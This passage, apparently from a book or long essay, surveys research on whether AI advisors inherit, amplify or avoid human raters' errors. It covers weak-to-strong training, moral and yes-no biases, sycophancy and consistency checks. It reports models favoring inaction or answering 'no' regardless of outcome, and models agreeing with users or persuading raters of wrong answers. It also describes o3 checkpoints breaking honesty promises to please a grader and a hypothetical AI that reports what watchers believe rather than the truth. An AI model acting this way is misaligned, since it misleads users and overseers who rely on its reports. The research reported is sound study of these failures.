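An AI advisor may also know more than its raters before they rate anything. Burns and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of human raters. They trained a model of GPT-2's class on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, then trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 ended up more accurate than the small model. When the researchers added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to rely on its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of its ability when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, as a reward model does.

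On questions with checkable answers, the gap between training on weak labels and training on correct ones has since narrowed. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a weak teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels was right. They then trained a stronger student on only the labels with the highest predicted chance of being right. In one experiment, the teacher answered 52.6 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly. The student scored 79.4 percent before training, 86.0 after training on an unfiltered sample of the teacher's labels, 87.1 after training on the filtered ones, and 87.0 after training on correct answers.

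This student was far better than its teacher from the start, so most of its knowledge cannot have come from the labels. More likely, it learned from them what kind of answer the task called for. Something similar may happen when people rate an advisor that already knows more than they do. But the filter had to learn from questions with known answers. It transferred to other question sets in the same format but worked less well across formats, for instance when the researchers moved it from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Developers who want to filter ratings of business advice or moral arguments have no comparable answer key.

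Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for simple models that a student can beat its teacher in three ways. The student can smooth out noise that the teacher fitted by mistake. It can have an inductive bias that suits the task better than the teacher's. Or it can learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from the teacher while keeping a harder part that it learned in pretraining. But if the teacher has already smoothed its own answers enough, and the student has the same kind of inductive bias, the student can never do better, which resembles the limit for Goldberg's averaged psychologists.

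### Which part of an error a student inherits

A more exact account of what passes from teacher to student comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth and consider a student that can learn only certain patterns, which is an extreme form of inductive bias. The teacher's error then splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that fits those patterns and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that does not:

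$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

$A$ is the student's minimum error, which it would make even if all its labels were correct, because the truth also contains patterns it cannot learn. The student reproduces all of $e_{\text{in}}$ and none of $e_{\text{out}}$, so it is more accurate than its teacher if $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

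Suppose trainee accountants score the prospects of small businesses and make two unrelated errors. They overrate firms that have already spent heavily and firms whose owners they know. A student model learns to predict their scores from the firms' accounts, which show spending but not friendships. In an example by Li and Cai, the teachers' squared error is 5 and the student's lowest possible error is 2. With those figures, if friendship accounts for 4 of the teachers' 5 and spending for 1, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teachers'. If the shares are reversed, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. The teachers are equally accurate in both cases, so we can't tell from their accuracy alone whether training on their scores will help.

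The premise that a learner carries its source's errors is therefore too strong, but the errors it drops may not be the important ones. In the best case, the student could represent the whole truth, so its floor is zero. It then improves on its teacher by exactly the squared distance between their answers, which means all of its disagreement with the teacher consists of corrections. Li and Cai credit this result to earlier work by Charikar and colleagues. Li and Cai's own results are for squared error and for students that adjust a weighted sum of fixed features, and they tested them only on synthetic data. Full training of a language model also changes the features, so there the split is more a useful picture than a formula.

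Other theoretical work is less encouraging. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) model a strong system that has learned many ways of answering but does not know which one people want, and a weak teacher that gives it biased examples of the right one. Training the strong system on those examples leaves an error that more data does not remove. An error also remains if the strong system rewrites the examples first, because it doesn't know exactly how the teacher is biased. This second method resembles using a model to extend a small set of human annotations to many new tasks. The researchers describe a procedure that would remove the error in their theoretical model, but say it may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

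### Does a more capable student filter less?

The identity suggests an uncomfortable answer. A more capable student can represent more of the truth, which lowers the floor, but it can also represent more of the teacher's error. A student that could learn every pattern would have a floor of zero and would copy its teacher exactly. In the example with the accountants:

| What the student can learn | Floor | Inherited error | Total |
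|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller part of the teachers' error | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The larger part of the teachers' error | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Giving the first student unlimited capacity would raise its error from 3 to 5. The student in the second row would improve, but only to its teachers' level. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that a better learner will model its raters' mistakes more exactly.

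Large language models can represent almost any pattern in their raters' behavior, including errors, so they filter out an error only when they don't learn it. With limited ratings and training, a model learns the patterns that are easy for it and may never learn the others. Moniri and Hassani cite a result that a student model much larger than its teacher can outperform the teacher only if training stops early, before the student has fitted the teacher's mistakes. Whether training passes on a human error therefore depends on whether the error is easier or harder for the model to learn than the truth.

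Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones did, which counts against the idea that capability always makes filtering worse. However, they warned that the result might not carry over to human teachers. A small language model's mistakes are rather arbitrary, and a large model is unlikely to have learned them in pretraining. Human mistakes are common in pretraining text, so a large model may need very few ratings to pick them up. But the same text contains the corrections, which may be just as easy to learn. Theory does not predict which of the two a model will learn, so measurements of current models are a better guide.

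Greater capability does reliably help a model filter out random errors in human feedback. A model that understands a subject well is less likely to learn the wrong answer from a tired rater's misclick.

### Errors that the data cannot reveal

Developers who want to correct for the errors that raters share would first have to find them. They can't do this by comparing raters with each other, because disagreement only shows how the raters' errors differ. If three raters give a reply 6, 7 and 8 points, its true worth may be 7, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it may be 4, with errors of +2, +3 and +4. Developers would see the same ratings in both cases.

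Li and Cai prove a general version of this for unlabeled data, meaning any number of further questions with the teachers' answers but without the correct ones. They construct two worlds in which each of two teachers gives the same answers in both. A student trained on the first teacher's answers has a squared error 3 lower than the teacher's in one world and 1 higher in the other. No method based only on the teachers' answers can distinguish the two worlds, however much computing it uses.

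Correct answers solve the problem, and few may be needed. Li and Cai show that with five teachers, at most four unknown quantities determine how much weight each teacher should get, no matter how complex the student is. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to the number of correct answers. In the bakery example, following a few hundred businesses, some that borrowed and some that didn't, would reveal a shared error that another million ratings would not. Methods that train a model without human labels try to get around the problem by looking for consistency instead. For some questions, including many moral ones, nobody can obtain the correct answers that this remedy requires.

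People's behavior has a related ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that observes everything a person would do in every situation and tries to infer what the person wants. They describe the person's behavior $\pi$ as the result of a reward $R$, which stands for the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's biases:

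$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behavior. When the bakery owner takes out the loan, she may want financial security and be falling for the sunk-cost fallacy, or she may want to keep the bakery open more than almost anything else and be reasoning well. She might even want to be rid of it and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what serves her goals. Each account predicts the loan, and one can extend each to fit everything else she does.

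Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot separate a person's goals from her biases just by preferring the simplest explanation of her behavior, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Another is that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. A realistic account, with human goals and a long list of human biases, is probably more complicated than either. The learner therefore also needs an assumption about what people want or how they err, and it cannot get that assumption from behavior alone.

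People can usually infer each other's goals well enough because they share assumptions, such as that someone who later regrets a choice probably made a mistake. An AI advisor can learn these assumptions from text in which people describe their regrets and name their fallacies, which gives it much more evidence than behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule this out, but it does mean that the advisor's idea of which choices are errors comes partly from what people say about errors. If nearly everyone regards some bias as good sense, the text may contain no hint that it needs correcting.

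### Reporting the truth or reporting what people believe

An advisor that has worked out the truth may still not report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, illustrate this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with an AI that operates the locks and sensors of a vault containing a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and blocks the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The AI can represent the theft internally, using its other sensors and its knowledge of how the vault works, but the people watching the video don't know about it. They want to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can reward only the answers that seem right to them.

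Two ways of answering would score well in this training. A direct translator looks up what the AI knows about the diamond and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. When people can see what is going on, both give the same answers and earn the same score. If the training data also includes cases in which people were fooled, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistakes. Developers can try to leave such cases out, but then the two score equally, and which one the model learns depends on inductive bias.

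Christiano, Cotra and Xu give reasons why training might produce the simulator. An advanced AI may represent the world very differently from how we do, which would make translation complicated, while a model of human beliefs is useful for many other tasks, so the AI may already have one. They considered several remedies, including penalties for complicated or slow answering methods, and for each they found a conceivable situation in which training would still produce the simulator. They were looking for any plausible way a remedy could fail, so their report does not establish that failure is likely. Direct translation might be easy for a model that has learned from vast amounts of text to describe things in human terms.

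A human simulator may have the correct answer available and not use it, whereas the student in the accountants example avoided an error because it could not represent that error. Suppose that most raters don't recognize a personal guarantee in a loan contract. An advisor could learn from law books how clause 14 affects the bakery owner's house and still tell her that the contract looks standard, because raters would think so. More pretraining would improve its knowledge of contracts without changing what it tells her. The network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained shows that a model's internal activity can contain usable evidence about whether its answer is right, at least where there is an answer key to train on.

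Testers who know more than the raters can catch some advisors that predict what people believe instead of reporting the truth. They can ask about contracts that the raters usually misread and compare the advisor's answers with a lawyer's. An advisor that repeats the raters' misreading has learned to report their beliefs. One that gives the lawyer's answer may be reporting the truth, or it may have learned to predict what well-informed people believe. These two kinds of advisor would give different answers only on questions that the lawyer also gets wrong.

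## Do today's models share the errors of the people who trained them?

Today's models share some of the errors of the people who trained them. Researchers have so far found three kinds of error in AI models. An inherited error is a human error that a model makes about as often as people do. An amplified error is a human error that a model makes more often or more strongly than people do. A foreign error is one that people rarely make. If an advisor counts the bakery owner's 90,000 dollars as a reason to borrow, it has inherited her mistake. If its verdict depends on whether she asks "Should I take the loan?" or "Should I turn the loan down?", the error is foreign.

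### A preference for doing nothing

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. It uses pairs of questions about the same situation. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering by the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who decides by whether the deer should die will answer yes to one question and no to the other. Answering no to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, so those answers favor inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

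Some people could defend that pattern because they think ordering a killing is worse than allowing one, so Lee and colleagues do not claim that acting or not acting is morally better. But such advice depends on what happens to be under way, and the person asking may not realize it.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) make the main comparison with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set a person's own interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether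 or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the group problems, but mostly when altruism required no action. One problem was about someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether the question was about quitting or staying. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting and 99.25 percent when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. If the models had simply given more weight to other people's interests, they should have been more altruistic than people in both cases.

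Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in a second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third, with 491 participants and everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. All four models are now old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

The OMIT benchmark covers more models, though it has no human participants. Its 218 pairs produced these results:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
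|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
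| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |

In all three model families with two sizes (12B means 12 billion parameters), the larger model showed less omission bias. Lee and colleagues do not treat this as a general rule, since models in the same family may also differ in their training. A model with a low rate of inaction can still be affected by the wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action both times in almost a quarter of the pairs, so it is biased toward action. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 do not clearly favor either action or inaction. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024.

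The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues began with 657 usable pairs and kept only those on which a panel of AI personas, each prompted to follow a different ethical theory, disagreed. For the eight models in their main test, the average rate of inaction both times was 30 percent on the selected pairs but about 17 percent on a random sample of all the pairs. The models also had to answer with a bare yes or no. When they could reason step by step first, the average fell from 30 to 14 percent, although the share choosing action both times rose from 6 to 14 percent. Asking a model to argue against its first answer raised the rate of inaction to 40 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has chosen inaction, further reasoning may only rationalize the choice.

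Models can differ widely in their advice on two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. In the footbridge version, someone must push a man onto the tracks to stop the trolley. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests for advice on each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time and never advised pushing the man. The reasoning model o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2 percent of the time and pushing the man 40.1 percent of the time. Like people, both models favored pushing the man much less often than pulling the lever. Researchers had already found this pattern in the older GPT-3.5 models, according to *A moral Turing test*.

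Models also amplify some biases unrelated to morality. In one experiment, players spent points to uncover the values of hidden prizes before choosing a basket. Researchers gave a text version of this game to 14 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Misleading nudges swayed the models far more than they swayed people, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

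The evidence on the bakery owner's own mistake is weaker. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models on scenarios involving sunk costs, irrelevant starting figures and similar traps. Adding the trap moved the models' answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. That average covers several biases, so it does not show how the models handle sunk costs in particular. Telling the models to distrust mental shortcuts made their answers slightly less accurate.

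### Answers that depend on the word "no"

Cheung and colleagues also found an error that people hardly make, which they call a yes–no bias. For example, a model may answer no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. 404 Media reports that in the study based on Reddit, rewording the question this way produced a gap of 4.6 percentage points in people's answers and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models' answers.

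The bias toward answering "no" complicates the OMIT results because "no" means inaction in both versions of each pair. A model with only that bias would appear to prefer inaction. To separate the bias from a real preference for inaction, Cheung and colleagues changed the wording in their second study while keeping the physical action the same, and they found both.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated what causes such flips in ten newer models, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be the chance that a model endorses a course of action when it has to say "yes" to do so, and $p_{\text{no}}$ the chance when it has to say "no". The bias is

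$$b = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}.$$

A consistent model scores 0, and one that always says "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91. Huang also changed the order of the two answers, which showed that −0.70 of this came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards whichever answer came second. The model did not tend to reject proposals as such.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, it scored −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model leaned strongly towards affirming whatever the question proposed, scoring +0.42 out of a maximum of 1. It leaned towards approving of an action when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing the same action when asked whether it opposed it. The usual check of asking a question both ways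 would have missed this bias.

Every configuration that Huang tested had at least one bias of this kind, and newer models were not consistently better. Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. With maximum reasoning, all of Claude Opus 5's biases were small. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, they chose one course in 97.5 percent of responses, and their decisions closely matched separate ratings of how acceptable each course was. Most of the models therefore seem to have a fairly stable view of a dilemma, which a forced yes or no can obscure. The bakery owner would do better to ask for a written judgment than for a one-word answer.

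Other researchers have found similar effects in earlier models. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instead leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question increased the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models' moral views match people's did not hold.

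### Which stage of training is responsible?

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model with no further training, a version trained further to be a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that the company had "paradoxically" caused these biases by trying to produce behavior that it and its users considered good.

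Ratings are poorly suited to catching a yes–no bias. A rater sees one conversation at a time, and a cautious "no" can look sensible in each. To notice that the answers contradict each other, the rater would have to see opposite wordings of the same question.

Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose two replies to a dilemma are equally good, and 55 percent of raters prefer the one that advises caution. A reward model fitted as intended gives the cautious reply a lead $\Delta r$ of about 0.2 points. In the textbook version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best the model can do is to change its odds of giving the cautious reply as follows:

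$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If the model initially gave the two replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the model advises caution 88 percent of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.05, it does so 98 percent of the time. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, and nobody has shown that this process caused the biases in Llama. But the formula explains how people with a mild bias could produce a model with a much stronger one.

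*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. The study measured 32 biases and swapped finetuning data between models that had different patterns of bias. The resulting patterns depended mostly on the pretrained model rather than the finetuning data. Random variation in training made only a small difference.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Cheung and colleagues studied two moral biases in one family of models, whereas the swapping experiment covered many biases and later training in following instructions. Pretraining could supply most human biases, and training on ratings could then strengthen the few that make a reply look prudent or agreeable. A model that has only been pretrained also often answers direct questions erratically, which could hide a bias it already has. Centaur is some evidence against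 this last explanation, because it had received further training and still lacked the two biases.

### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to, is more directly linked to ratings. In 2023, a team led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic examined how people compared answers and found that they were more likely to prefer an answer if it agreed with the user's stated views. Both people and reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that supported a user's mistake over a correct one.

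In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied what happens when raters have too little time to check answers thoroughly. After training on human feedback, a model became better at persuading people that its answers were right, but it was not right more often, so people approved more of its wrong answers. For an independent check, this is worse than a model that simply agrees with its raters, because the model became more convincing about the errors they failed to notice.

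Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured how readily nine models change their answers under pressure. They asked each model factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then asked again after adding, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favored the other answer. On factual questions, the models abandoned 32 percent of their right answers and corrected 40 percent of their wrong ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on moral questions.

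This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3 percent of the time, as random guesses would. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure towards the benchmark's answer and pressure away from it are both just pressure to change its answer, so the two rates will be about equal whatever the model understands about morality. GPT-4o's score of 48.6 percent is also surprisingly low, which might be partly due to how the researchers converted the questions into a choice between two answers.

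Another of their results holds even if the benchmark is a poor guide to morality. When the models assigned an answer a probability above 90 percent, misleading pressure still changed it 41 percent of the time on moral questions and 19 percent of the time on factual ones. Models also differed greatly, with GPT-4o changing 13 percent of its answers under misleading pressure on moral questions and GPT-4o mini changing 68 percent. Instructing the models to ignore other people's opinions made them resist good and bad pressure almost equally. An advisor that drops its view when told that most people disagree is least useful on questions the majority gets wrong.

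All nine models are at least a generation old, and sycophancy may have changed since then. Huang cites Parikh's 2026 study of 45 models, which reports a reversal between generations. But newer training methods bring a related risk, because a model can learn to tailor its answers to whatever scores them, even when no person is involved.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 does what its grader rewards or what its developers want, using versions saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Models of either kind usually behave alike, because developers try to reward what they want. The researchers therefore gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty.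 In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9 percent if the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. As training continued, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences for programming style in 14 coding tests. Their behavior changed comparatively little when the researchers set users' wishes against developers' wishes without mentioning the grader. This suggests that the models had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general.

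The released o3 had further training, so these results do not show how it behaves with users. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training also speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. The o3 experiment used automated graders, and the researchers did not test whether a model would repeat a human rater's belief that it knew was false. Still, a model that adjusts its answers to its grader in this way resembles the human simulator, which reports what its raters would believe instead of what it has worked out.

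### Comparing errors question by question

To find out how often a model and a person are wrong about the same question, researchers have to give both the same questions and compare their answers one by one, because evidence of a shared bias doesn't show this. Studdiford and Lupyan did so in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), giving 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday cause and effect. In one, coffee is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People correctly chose "colder" 79 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1 percent chose "colder".

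Many models made errors on the same changes of wording as people did. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, the accuracy of one small model, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. The correlation was weaker for individual problems within a topic, but it held across most models even after the researchers allowed for how common the words were. In a second group of 70 people, the odds of getting a problem wrong were almost four times as high for someone who had already missed it once, so people's mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

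Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the cause of these errors. Some components responded to the details of a story, such as whether the object was coffee or stew, and others to its logical structure. Switching off the components that responded to details reduced the similarity between a model's pattern of answers and people's much more than switching off the others. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching a situation to familiar patterns. But some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Someone who hears that a cook turned on the stove may assume that the stove matters to the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it.

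The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, answered 90 percent and 87 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 71 percent for people. Their answers resembled people's less than those of less accurate models did, because they avoided common human mistakes. Burns and colleagues similarly found that larger student models copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes.

On puzzles with clear answers, people and models may struggle with quite different things. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a set of questions written to make models fail. People were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, at 76 percent, and most accurate on questions about images, at 84 percent. Eighteen models showed the opposite order, with 98 percent on mathematics and 83 percent on images. The percentages for people and models come from different selections of questions, so only the order is comparable.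 Among the final questions, models also did no better on those that all four human raters solved than on those that only three solved. If the same questions were hard for both people and models, the models should have done better on the questions that all four raters solved. The selection of questions probably exaggerates the contrast, since the question writers were looking for weaknesses in models.

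A correlation in difficulty is still an indirect measure of shared error. A more direct one starts with how often two judges are both right or both wrong, and corrects for how often this would happen by chance. Researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. For a person who errs on 10 percent of questions and an advisor who errs on 5 percent, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 86 percent ($0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05$). If they actually match on 86 percent, kappa is 0. If they match on 90 percent, as in the earlier example of errors clustered on hard questions, kappa is about 0.29. If all the advisor's errors fall among the person's, they match on 95 percent and kappa is about 0.64.

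Correcting for chance agreement matters because raw agreement can be high when one answer is much more common than the others. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports that people and some older models gave the same rating 79 percent of the time, but kappa, which makes this correction, was only 0.34 to 0.44 between people and models.

Most recent studies apply kappa to labels that people and models assign, not to whether their answers are right. The results vary widely:

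- Two people and an AI judge classified why other models' reasoning had failed, in the work reported in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026). Kappa was 0.66 between the two people, but no more than 0.09 between either person and the AI.
- In a similar task, labeling errors in the work of AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other. *AlphaDiana* (2026) gives kappas of 0.54 and 0.47.
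- For marking answers to riddles from many cultures as right or wrong, *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.80 both between two people and between people and AI judges. Yet two AI judges both accepted 9 percent of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected.

High agreement in such studies may mean that both judges are usually right, and kappa calculated from labels does not correct for that. To measure shared error, researchers would need to use questions with known answers and compare which ones each judge gets wrong. There is little such evidence about current models, especially for questions like the bakery owner's. Researchers therefore cannot yet reliably estimate how far an AI advisor's errors overlap with those of the people it advises, and an estimate based on riddles or arithmetic would be a poor substitute.

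### Independence without reliability

Even a good measure of overlap would need careful reading, because foreign errors lower it without making the advisor more useful. Suppose a person gets 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong. Three advisors each share some of those errors, and the second also makes 60 foreign ones:

| Advisor's errors | Kappa with the person | Person's errors exposed | Advisor right in disagreements |
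|---|---|---|---|
| 40 shared | 0.55 | 60 | 100% |
| 40 shared, 60 foreign | 0.33 | 60 | 50% |
| 20 shared | 0.31 | 80 | 100% |

The second and third advisors are both more independent of the person than the first, by about the same amount. The third achieves this by avoiding 20 human errors, so it catches 20 more of the person's mistakes. The second catches no more than the first and raises 60 false alarms. Removing an advisor's foreign errors would improve it, even though its remaining errors would be more correlated with people's. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) also argues that freedom from human biases doesn't guarantee good judgment.

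Foreign errors can be easier to notice. If the bakery owner's advisor tells her to turn down the loan, then tells her to take it when she rewords the question, she knows that one of the answers is wrong. She gets no such warning from an inherited error, because the advice sounds right to someone who makes the same mistake.

Amplified errors can be even harder to deal with. Suppose the bakery owner already finds it easier to carry on than to make a decision. An advisor with a stronger version of the same bias might tell her not to borrow and, when she asks about closing, not to close. Both answers sound prudent and are consistent with each other, but together they leave her losing money every month.

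## Can an AI find human errors by looking for inconsistency?

Two contradictory judgments cannot both be right, so an advisor that finds a contradiction can expose a mistake that no rater marked. For example, the bakery owner is willing to borrow for her own bakery but not for a stranger's identical one.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this idea to test systems whose answers nobody can check. The test uses questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting past the group stage. If the second forecast is 40 percent, at least one of the two is wrong, though the test can't show which. The paired questions that expose omission bias rely on the same idea.

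The person running the test can be much less skilled than the judge. In chess, rotating or mirroring a board without pawns usually doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tried this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In about 180 of them, the program's evaluation changed by more than a quarter of the full scale. Even without knowing which side is ahead, a beginner can see that at least one of the two evaluations must be badly wrong.

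AI can also find contradictions in what people have written. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that conflict with it. The system flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted another statement. This suggests that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. Eight experienced editors found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with the system than with other tools of their choice. In one inconsistency, a table dated a French dukedom to 1492, but the man who received it was born that year and received it in 1515.

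Just over half of the contradictions in a larger collection were numerical, and many of those numbers were off by one. These are mostly slips, which differ from article to article. Comparing articles would not reveal a mistake that all of them repeated.

### A model that labels its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to train models without human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model that has had no training on human feedback and a set of unlabeled examples, such as proposed solutions to math problems. The aim is to label each solution true or false. ICM works as follows:

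1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, and the model predicts the label from the examples already labeled.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, for instance by making two different answers to the same problem true, ICM compares the consistent ways of labeling the two and chooses the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the score of the whole set rises. If the score falls, ICM may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the longer the search has run.

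ICM repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and can return to earlier examples, so it can correct bad early guesses. Accepting an occasional fall in the score keeps the search from getting stuck with a mediocre set of labels. The score of a labeled set $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that label given all the other labeled examples. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability matters relative to logical consistency.

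At the usual starting value of $\alpha = 50$, a contradiction between two labels lowers the score by 2 points, because the formula counts it once for each label. The score falls by more than that if the model's confidence in a single label drops from 90 to 86 percent. Predictability can thus easily outweigh logical consistency in the score, which helps explain why Wen and colleagues had to add the separate repair in step 3.

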